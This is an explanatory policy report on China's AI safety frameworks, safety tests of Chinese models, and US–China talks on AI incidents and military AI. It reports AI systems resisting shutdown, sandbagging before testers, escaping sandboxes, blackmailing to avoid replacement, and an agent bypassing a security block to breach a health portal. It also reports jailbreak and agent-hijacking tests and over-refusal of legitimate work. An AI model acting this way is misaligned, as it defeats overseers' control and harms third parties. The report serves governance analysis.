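Since 2023 the Cyberspace Administration has issued few new binding rules on AI and has relied more on yearly guidance, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The guidance comes from TC260, a standards committee under the Administration. TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has issued a new version each September since.

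The 2025 version of TC260's framework was a clear change. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that TC260 warned that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed removing such knowledge from training data. It also proposed "circuit breakers" that would let people stop an AI system in an emergency. For the first time, an authoritative Chinese document discussed the dangers of open-weight models, which could make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The only remedy it proposed was to assess the flaws that such models pass on, which would not stop a criminal who has already downloaded one. The framework also sorted risks into five levels, from low to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

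TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes much further on loss of control. It cites industry reports of models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, hid their abilities from testers, and broke out of a test environment to attack real systems. It also says that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether it will develop beyond their ability to foresee and control it. American AI safety researchers worry about the same dangers.

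The same document calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority". It also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. TC260 treats both an American ban on chip sales and a model that resists shutdown as problems of anquan.

The frameworks are not law, but companies have reasons to follow them. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a Chinese legal scholar, said that regulators can judge companies against the new framework. A court might also use it to decide whether a developer was at fault.

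Other parts of the state have been less worried. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The incidents of 2026 may have changed some of these views.

Xi has spoken about AI safety more often. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, that AI brought "unprecedented" risks as well as opportunities. In July 2026 he attended China's main AI conference for the first time. During his visit to Washington that September, he said that AI must stay under human control, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee 2026). Such statements commit him to very little, but they make it safer for Chinese officials and scientists to work on AI safety.

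China's AI safety institutions are still weak. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which calls itself the counterpart of the AI safety institutes in Britain and the US, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The association is a network of existing organisations. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* questioned what authority the association had within China, how it related to the government and whether it could test models.

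Research is growing faster. Concordia AI, which published its latest *State of AI Safety in China* report in July 2026, counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025. Most of the research groups are at universities, and it is unclear how much money reaches independent researchers, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). More papers do not necessarily make the models safer. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, Concordia AI's measures of risk had risen severalfold.

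### How do Chinese models perform in safety tests?

Chinese models have usually been easier to misuse than leading American ones, although the best have improved. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tried a common jailbreak on DeepSeek's models, wording requests in a way that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they were working on.

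Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better in July 2026. CAISI tried 31 publicly known methods of hijacking agents on it, and none worked. The model also refused most of the 30 openly malicious questions about hacking. But it answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did. It also refused none of the software attack tasks, which had no openly malicious wording, so its safeguards seem to detect malicious wording better than harmful tasks.

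Moonshot's Kimi K3 also complied with requests to carry out cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested it on a simulated company network, using a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models reached step 28.5 on average, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The network had no active defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack. By October, Moonshot had begun to restrict Kimi's use for cyberattacks, Concordia AI reported.

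Models that refuse less can sometimes help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents after American models declined to help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

CAISI has also tested for censorship. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points when CAISI asked about them in Chinese, but only 7% in English. Moonshot apparently trained it mainly to satisfy the rules for Chinese users.

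CAISI is not a neutral tester, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip sales to China and promotes American AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek as proof that "American AI dominates".

CAISI's testing method can also favour American models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any extra filters that Z.ai may use on its service, but left the American companies' filters on when it tested safeguards. This is a fair way to compare the risk of criminal misuse, because criminals can download GLM-5.2 but not the American models, though it is a less fair measure of how careful Z.ai is with its customers.

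Developers have an interest in the results too. DeepSeek's V4 Pro model was about two months behind American models on the tests DeepSeek chose, but eight months behind on the tests CAISI chose. CAISI (2026) had committed to its tests in advance, which makes its result more credible.

Testers outside the US government have reached similar conclusions about safeguards. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or biology tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The same Chinese state-affiliated think tank that gave loss of control a low priority also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against cyberattacks. This is the strongest support for those conclusions,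 because the think tank has little reason to make Chinese models look bad.

### What do the companies publish?

Chinese developers publish very little about the safety of their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. The companies had published safety results for only 31 of them (3.6%), and for nine by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

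The companies may have tested more models privately, and those that offer public chatbots in China must submit test results to the regulator. But those tests mostly concern content, so even good unpublished results would be weak evidence that a model cannot help make a weapon. The 857 releases also include old models, many of them too weak to pose much danger, so a count of only the most capable models would be more useful.

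Anthropic, OpenAI and Google usually publish a long safety report with each major model, and some include embarrassing results. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer who planned to replace it. But Google published its first safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model in March 2025. The companies choose most of what they disclose, and a detailed report does not prove that a model is safe.

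Chinese practice has begun to change. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 and limited the model's most sensitive hacking features to approved security partners. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said he knew of no Chinese developer that had previously publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons. The delay gives defenders time to fix their software, but Z.ai admits that it cannot control how people modify the model once it publishes the weights.

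In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that Chinese companies are finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. ByteDance, for example, has set up a new safety department.

### Concern, censorship or diplomacy?

One interpretation is that "AI safety" in China is mainly a more appealing name for censorship. China Media Project makes a version of this argument about a December 2024 pledge by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, to test their models for safety. Some Western researchers saw the pledge as a sign that Chinese and US developers agreed about catastrophic risks. But ten of the 17 companies also helped write the standard with the 31 risks, so China Media Project suspects that political security was a large part of what the companies meant by safety.

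This reading fits the binding rules well because it explains why the regulator tests chatbots and ignores models that companies use in-house. But it does not explain why TC260 wrote about biological weapons and models that resist shutdown. Neither subject is useful for censorship, and the regulator already had all the power over chatbots it needed.

A second reading is that China uses the language of safety as diplomacy aimed at developing countries. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI plan, China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. It offered poorer countries help with infrastructure and training, and a greater say in the rules. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* found detailed safety proposals in the plan, but no clear account of how to carry them out. When China hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation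 forum in November 2026, a Chinese official announced an "important consensus" on AI but gave no details (Stan, 2026, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says*).

Diplomatic aims explain these proposals better than they explain the yearly frameworks. Sheehan and Singer point out that TC260 released the 2025 version during a domestic cybersecurity week, even though the UN General Assembly was meeting the following week. The 2026 version also came out at the cybersecurity week, in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Both versions have official English translations, but their main readers are probably Chinese regulators and companies.

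The third reading, that Chinese officials are sincerely worried, fits the frameworks best. They could be worried without sharing Western values, because a Party that wants to control everything has a strong reason to fear an AI that nobody controls. Against this reading, the state encourages companies to publish powerful models and does not make them test for the dangers TC260 describes. But the US has no federal law requiring such tests either, and few people take that as evidence that US officials are all unworried.

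The concern is therefore probably real, but it still ranks below political control and economic growth. That could change quickly, because China often turns guidance into binding rules. Some of the labelling standards based on the 2024 framework took effect within a year. TC260 has since proposed eight standards for AI agents, six of them for the next year or two, and wants limits on how far agents can act on their own. Frontier safety will have become a real requirement in China if the regulator refuses to approve a model that fails these standards, as it already can when a chatbot gives a politically unacceptable answer about Taiwan.

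## What have the two countries agreed on AI safety so far?

The US and China have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, to hold talks on AI, and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. They have published only a sentence or two on each point, and that text does not limit what their companies may build. The US also reports an agreement on other military uses of AI, but China does not mention it in its account of the same meeting.

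### From Bletchley to Lima

On November 1, 2023, the US, China, 26 other countries and the EU issued the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that they should deal with the danger together. The declaration created no duties. The next day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies to test new models for dangerous abilities.

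Two weeks later, President Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to start government talks on AI. American security officials and diplomats met a Chinese team led by the foreign ministry for the first round in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, "including by" China, but didn't specify what misuse. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, and wanted the United Nations to be the main place for making rules. No second round took place under Biden.

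In 2024, the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's UN resolution on AI. The American resolution, adopted in March, called for safe and trustworthy AI systems. China's, adopted in July, called for helping poorer countries build and use AI. Neither resolution was binding or covered military uses.

The most specific agreement came on November 16, 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control and to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. This was a change in China's public position. Two months earlier, it had declined to endorse a declaration with similar language on nuclear weapons, which about 60 countries backed at a conference in Seoul.

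The promise required little of either government, since neither was known to want a machine to launch its missiles. It also covers only the final decision to launch. Either country can still use AI to analyse radar signals or recommend targets, and a president who acts on a false warning from an AI system would still be making that decision.

At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, but the US, by then under Trump, refused.

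### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. According to *世界周刊丨中美AI "拐点"？* (2026), by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, they agreed to hold government talks on the subject, but Lim and Kok reported that the idea came up and was not formalised. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising", while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the promise of the new channels for dialogue as uncertain.

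The talks began in New York on September 20, when Bessent and He Lifeng met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. Four days later Xi visited the White House, and in November Trump went to Shenzhen. The two governments described these meetings differently.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York, September 20 | The AI dialogue now exists, and the US has proposed a system for reporting AI incidents | The teams "held dialogues on AI-related issues" |
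| Washington, September 23–25 | The countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November", and agreed to set up a channel for "SI incidents" | The countries agreed to establish an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November", and to set up a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November 19 | The leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI | Xi said the countries should work together against AI risks and keep AI under human control |

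The Washington agreement is the firmest of the three. The White House and China's State Council published nearly identical sentences, so officials probably negotiated the wording. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions side by side. The governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

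In the Washington texts, the US uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it suggests something fake, and on September 29 he ordered the US government to use the new term. The White House said that Xi had agreed to use it too, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text kept "AI". The difference is minor, but it is a reason to be careful when only one government reports an agreement.

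### AI safety inside the trade talks

The New York session was part of the eighth round of trade negotiations. China's readout, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is almost entirely about trade, with one sentence on AI. Four days later, the commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Neither statement mentions the American proposal for a channel to report incidents, though the two governments announced the channel later that week.

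This is very different from 2024, when diplomats and security officials ran the talks. The trade negotiators have the advantage of meeting often and having both leaders' attention. The 2024 talks, in Geneva, had neither and stopped after one round.

The risk is that a fight over tariffs or chips could stop the safety talks too, or that one side could offer safety measures in exchange for trade concessions. China did something similar in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks because the US was selling weapons to Taiwan.

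The two sides also disagree about who wanted the talks. According to a July report in Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration had asked for them because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI. Bessent presents the talks as a way for the leading country to manage shared risks.

### Did the November session happen?

It is unclear whether the November session took place. On November 10, Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In October, officials were discussing whether AI cooperation could be one of the summit's results (The Star, *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks*, 2026).

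But the Chinese readout of the summit, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), does not mention a dialogue session, the exchange of testing practices or the alert channel. On November 24, five days after the summit, a column in the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the next session as set for November. Washington could perhaps count the leaders' conversation as the exchange it had promised "by November", but that would be a poor substitute for a meeting of people who test models.

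Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The known agenda is trade, including tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the tariff truce. Neither government has named an AI agreement as a goal for Miami. But in Shenzhen they agreed to write an "action plan" for the whole relationship, which could include AI.

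### Humans in military decisions

The evidence for the Shenzhen military agreement is an interview Bessent gave to CNBC the next day. According to AsiaOne, he described the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

A drone that chose and attacked a truck by itself would break the first rule but probably not the second. The same is true of the automatic guns that American warships have carried for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, since a sailor may not have time to approve each shot. The leaders therefore more likely meant the second rule, if they discussed the details at all.

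"Involved" is also a weak word. An officer who approves 200 targets an hour from an AI-generated list is involved in every decision. CCTV retold a September CNN report about American forces who prepared to board a merchant ship because intelligence indicated that it was carrying nuclear material. An officer rechecked the intelligence and found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Human involvement worked there because the officer doubted the intelligence, but an officer who believed it would also have met Bessent's standard.

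China's readout neither confirms nor contradicts Bessent. Xi's call to keep AI under human control could cover weapons, but he has said the same about AI in general. The leaders may well have agreed on something in private, since their governments had already endorsed caution about military AI when they met in Lima. But an agreement that only one side has described is much weaker than the Lima statement, which both published.

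Bessent also runs the Treasury, not the armed forces. The Pentagon adopted an "AI-first" strategy this year and fought Anthropic over the company's refusal to allow Claude in fully autonomous weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

### How would the alert channel work?

Each government would quickly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own country's models. Suppose an American company's agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese bank. The bank's engineers see an attack coming from American servers, and officials in Beijing cannot tell whether it is an accident or the work of American intelligence. Washington could use the channel to say that nobody ordered the attack, identify the system responsible and explain how to block it. Beijing could ask questions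 before deciding whether to retaliate.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel could help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis, when either side might miscalculate. He said the governments need named contact points, categories of incident and emergency procedures for this to work. They have published none of these, and past hotlines between the two countries have not worked consistently.

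It is unclear whether the channel is operating. By early October, Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, had told CCTV that he understood it was already running. But on November 10, Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it. Rudd may have heard about an early or informal version.

Public statements do not identify who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Treasury and He Lifeng's office negotiated it, but neither has much reason to employ people who can diagnose a runaway AI agent at any hour. On the American side, CAISI has the technical staff, and the armed forces have experience of crisis communication. China would also have to choose among several bodies, including the internet regulator and the Ministry of State Security. American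 officials might share less with the ministry because it is an intelligence agency.

The governments also have to decide what counts as an incident. Bessent has spoken of "serious" incidents and of threats to national security, but many of the failures so far would be hard to classify. In June, an OpenAI agent collecting medical data broke into an Australian government health portal after a security system blocked it. The breach was serious for Australia but did no direct harm to China. Chinese officials would still benefit from knowing about it, because a Chinese company's agents might fail in the same way.

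Reporting is harder still for open-weight models. If a criminal in a third country modifies a Chinese model and uses it to attack an American hospital, Beijing may know less about the attack than Washington does. A rule that each government reports on its own country's models would then make the less informed government responsible for reporting.

The governments also have not explained what happens after an alert. They have not said whether the country that receives it can ask for technical details, or whether the sender must shut the system down or can simply promise to investigate. Any useful warning reveals a weakness that the other side could exploit, so officials will be tempted to say little or wait until they have fixed the problem.

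The largest gap may be the role of companies. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 connected governments that controlled their own missiles, but companies run the most capable AI models, so their engineers will usually learn of an incident before any official does. On September 28, OpenAI publicly apologised for the Australian break-in, about three months after it happened. A channel between governments cannot carry a prompt warning if the company has not yet told its own government. Manoj Harjani, the Singapore researcher, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a key missing element. OpenAI seems interested. Its head of global policy, Chris Lehane, told CCTV that the company had discussed a kind of "red telephone" between the two countries.

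Even a good alert channel helps only after something has gone wrong. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri therefore argues that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected would be a modest start. Trump is an obstacle to anything stronger. When he agreed to the channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

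### What the experts contributed

Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1 and talks between private experts Track 2. Because the experts cannot commit their countries to anything, they can discuss ideas that officials are not ready to propose. Many of these experts are former officials or advise current ones.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists from China and the West, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. These red lines are much more specific than anything the two governments have agreed on. TC260's 2026 framework shows that Chinese regulators now worry about several of the same dangers,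 but those concerns could have come from published research or actual incidents rather than from the dialogues.

The Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, where Sun works, have held talks on AI and national security since 2019. R. David Edelman, a former White House technology adviser who has taken part for seven years, discussed the talks in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). By the summer of 2026, shared concerns included AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological threats.

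The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is the best candidate for an official text that adopted a Track 2 idea. Experts from both countries had discussed keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions for years before their presidents endorsed human control. But the US had already made the same commitment on its own in its 2022 nuclear policy review, so the experts did not have to invent it. They more likely helped make an existing American policy acceptable in Beijing, probably by helping Chinese officials see that it was not a trap.

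## Why would rivals cooperate on AI safety, and on what?

The US and China could both gain from cooperating on AI safety while they compete, because some AI failures would hurt them both. Sharing incident warnings and general testing methods would help both countries and reveal fairly little of their research. Limits on self-improving AI might prevent far more harm, but each country would have to show the other much more of its research.

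### Four arguments for cooperation

The most common argument is about shared harm:

1. An AI system may escape its developer's control, or criminals may steal it.
2. The damage could reach both countries.
3. Neither government can prevent such failures in the other country's companies.
4. Working together would make the failures rarer or less harmful.

By September 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot had all gone beyond what their testers intended, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026). Companies in both countries therefore have this problem, and the break-in at the Australian health portal showed that it can cross borders. The damage so far has been limited. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a much worse outcome: a superintelligence escapes and both superpowers lose.

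The claim that cooperation would help is less certain, because each country can do a lot of safety work by itself. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) records that in 2023, scientists from China and the West asked leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. An American company could do that without China's help. The two countries' shared interest in preventing theft is also limited to keeping models away from criminals and terrorists, because each country is among the thieves the other fears most.

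Another argument is that both countries can gain from an agreement if they would rather slow down together than race, because either one risks losing its lead by slowing down alone.

Whether the two countries would keep an agreement to slow down depends on how dangerous they think racing is. Suppose a government values winning at 10, a draw at 6 and a disaster at 0, and expects no disaster if both countries slow down. Keeping the agreement is then worth 6. If the government thinks cheating would bring a 70% chance of winning and a 30% chance of disaster, cheating is worth 7 (0.7 × 10), so it does better to cheat. If it thinks the chance of disaster is 50%, cheating is worth only 5, and it does better to keep the agreement. Joint research on the risks could therefore make an agreement more likely, even if the research itself involves no promises. The two governments are currently far from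 such an agreement, since Trump rejects a slowdown.

Cooperation could also stop an accident from becoming a conflict, as the alert channel is meant to do. This argument needs the fewest assumptions, because it holds whether or not superintelligence is near and whichever country leads. But a government that had ordered a cyberattack would also call it an accident. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to make a habit of talking before a crisis. Officials who have dealt with each other for years have a better chance of telling an honest explanation from a false one.

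Finally, rivals can use talks to learn about each other. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July 2026 that dialogue lets the US see China's "successes and failures" in AI. Chow reported her saying that if the US stayed away, it would lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. Her argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials a good reason to say little. Beijing can also use the talks to learn about American weaknesses.

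Rivals can share some safety lessons without exposing a weakness. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. American officials, who were still discussing the idea, could have learned from how those requirements worked in practice.

### Nuclear weapon locks

In the early 1960s, the US shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives two reasons why this was possible. Both countries clearly gained from preventing an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets.

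RAND adds that American and Soviet experts had dealt with each other before. A lack of such contacts later made it harder for the US to share the technology with China and Pakistan. It also helped that the US needed nothing in return and would have been no worse off if Soviet engineers had ignored the designs.

AI safety methods are often unsafe to explain to a rival, because many of them also make a model more useful, whereas a lock on a bomb does not make the bomb more powerful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. This training can make the model refuse dangerous requests, but it can also make it follow orders better or promote Communist Party ideology. RAND notes that research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs too, which would be especially valuable to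 Chinese developers because they are short of chips.

Even a pure safety device can increase risk. American officials worried that Pakistan would keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness if it had better locks. A developer with better safeguards might likewise use AI for riskier purposes, such as weapons.

Containment may be the closest AI equivalent to the locks. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on building "sandboxes" (closed test environments) that advanced models cannot escape, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). A better sandbox does not make the model inside it more capable, and Americans would be safer if Moonshot used one.

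Personal contacts like those that helped in the 1960s are weaker between the US and China. The two countries opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but their rivalry has since derailed official work on nuclear security. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, still brings experts from both countries together at the centre (NTI, 2026).

### The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

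In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped into each other and their aircraft made threatening passes. The US proposed talks in 1968, and the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It banned mock attacks on the other side's ships and required surveillance ships to keep a safe distance, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The navies shared information about incidents through their attachés and met every year to discuss them. The agreement did not limit the size or weapons of either fleet.

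In 1985, US Navy Secretary John Lehman said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Warmer relations in the 1970s might explain part of the fall, but the Incidents at Sea agreement also survived much worse relations. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes a dispute in April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The US accused Soviet forces of breaking the rules six times in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which was watching their exercises. Navy leaders considered postponing the annual review, but a legal adviser said it was the proper place to complain. So the Americans went to Moscow, though they turned down the lavish social events.

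The meetings changed behaviour on both sides. Lehman said that a pattern of Soviet harassment stopped after the US raised it, and that the US changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers after Moscow complained. The American and Russian navies were still holding the reviews in 2019, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019).

Both navies wanted fewer accidents, and the US and China now have a similar reason to want fewer AI incidents. But a captain can see which ship hit his, while investigators may need weeks to trace a cyberattack. The naval officers at the reviews could also change how their own crews behaved, whereas Bessent and He Lifeng do not command the engineers at OpenAI and Moonshot.

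A naval agreement between the US and China has worked less well. In January 1998 their defence ministries set up regular talks on safety at sea, using many of the 1972 provisions, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. A Chinese fighter still collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001. In 2022, China cancelled the talks to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

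In *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, Pedrozo (2012), a specialist in the law of the sea, partly credits the 1972 agreement with improving conduct between the American and Soviet navies, but opposes a similar one with China. One reason is that Chinese fishing trawlers and law enforcement vessels cause much of the trouble, and an agreement between navies would not cover them. An AI agreement between governments that ignored companies would have the same gap.

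### What is safe to share?

Bucknall and colleagues considered what could go wrong if rivals cooperated in four areas of technical safety work, though they ran no experiments. Cooperation might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or let the rival plant a backdoor (a hidden way into a system).

| Area | Example | A main danger | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
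| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn how a data centre is protected | Safer |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A country pushes standards that favour its own companies | Safer |
| Infrastructure | Sharing a computer cluster for safety research | The rival uses it to build harmful systems | Riskier |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | The tests help the rival improve its own models | Riskier |

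Verification is a good candidate for cooperation because it can be limited to confirming specific claims. For example, under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, so each knew in advance how much the other would see. Protocols are also a good candidate because they mostly consist of what both sides already know.

Evaluations are riskier because testers look for ways to get the best performance out of a model. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built that instruction into some products. A tester who shares such a technique may be showing a rival how to improve its own models.

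The analysis is limited mainly because it compares dangers but leaves out specific benefits. A shared definition of an incident is safe partly because it changes little. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more optimistic about evaluations. It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, competitors that share safety information, and lists some risk evaluations as areas where rivals could cooperate. The two positions are compatible if countries share tests for reliability or false answers and keep their cyberattack tests private.

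### Where do the two countries already agree?

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for concerns the two countries already share. In April 2024 they collected 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They sorted 430 passages from these documents by the risk or policy each described. Two researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject and settled differences by discussion.

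Agreement between the countries was strong on making AI reliable and open to its users, on using AI to improve safety, and on consulting experts and companies. It was moderate on dangerous abilities, cybersecurity and testing, and weak on privacy and legal liability.

The United States and China could mean different things even when both mentioned the same danger. The question in American documents was how much AI would add to a person's ability to build a chemical weapon. A Chinese state institute also tested models on hazardous chemicals, but it listed the subject with gambling and pornography as forbidden content.

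Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that the governments discuss how to test AI for abilities that threaten national security, and how to keep advanced AI away from terrorists and other non-state groups. They recommended leaving ordinary product safety to standards bodies.

The American side of the comparison is out of date because it relied heavily on a 2023 order by President Biden that Trump has since cancelled. The Chinese side has also changed. In 2024 TC260, the Chinese standards committee, removed a mention of chemical and biological weapons from a draft standard, but its recent frameworks discuss such weapons openly. Agreement on this danger is probably stronger now than when the researchers collected their documents.

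### Which areas look most promising?

The table starts with the areas that offer the most benefit for the least exposure. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Area | Benefit to both | What it reveals | A possible start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident alerts | High: they could stop an accident from becoming a conflict | Some: the failure, and perhaps the weakness behind it | A short standard form and named contacts |
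| Testing methods | High for loss of control, lower for ordinary faults | Little if general, a lot if they include ways to get more out of a model | Common risk categories and sandbox designs |
| Biological misuse by third parties | High: an epidemic could spread to both | Some: detailed tests contain dangerous knowledge | Agreement on which abilities are too dangerous to release |
| Human control of weapons | Moderate: fewer accidental attacks | Little for a promise, a lot for proof | A list of decisions that need a person |
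| Cyber misuse by third parties | Moderate: both suffer from criminals, but they also hack each other | A lot: defences and unrepaired software flaws | Warnings about criminal groups |
| Limits on self-improving AI | Possibly the highest: they could slow the most dangerous part of the race | The most: unreleased models and research methods | A shared definition of self-improvement |

Countries can start exchanging incident alerts by sharing very little information. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) suggests that each report describe the incident, the systems involved, and the type and severity of harm. It also proposes sharing near misses, which would let each country learn from a failure before anyone is hurt. China Daily reported that Kyle Chan of Brookings would start with "selective sharing", which could include discussing incidents that are already public.

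Loss of control is a better subject for cooperation on testing than cyberattacks. Sheehan proposed exchanges on models that may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Both countries need to solve this problem, since their own developers could mistake a model that behaves well only during tests for a safe one. A solution would do little to help either country attack the other.

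Cooperating against cyber misuse is harder, although the US has shown interest. Before the September talks, it suggested that American and Chinese AI companies "police themselves" and share information to prevent attacks, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). Companies could probably exchange warnings about a criminal gang, but they would be much less willing to reveal a software flaw that the other country's spies could use before anyone fixed it.

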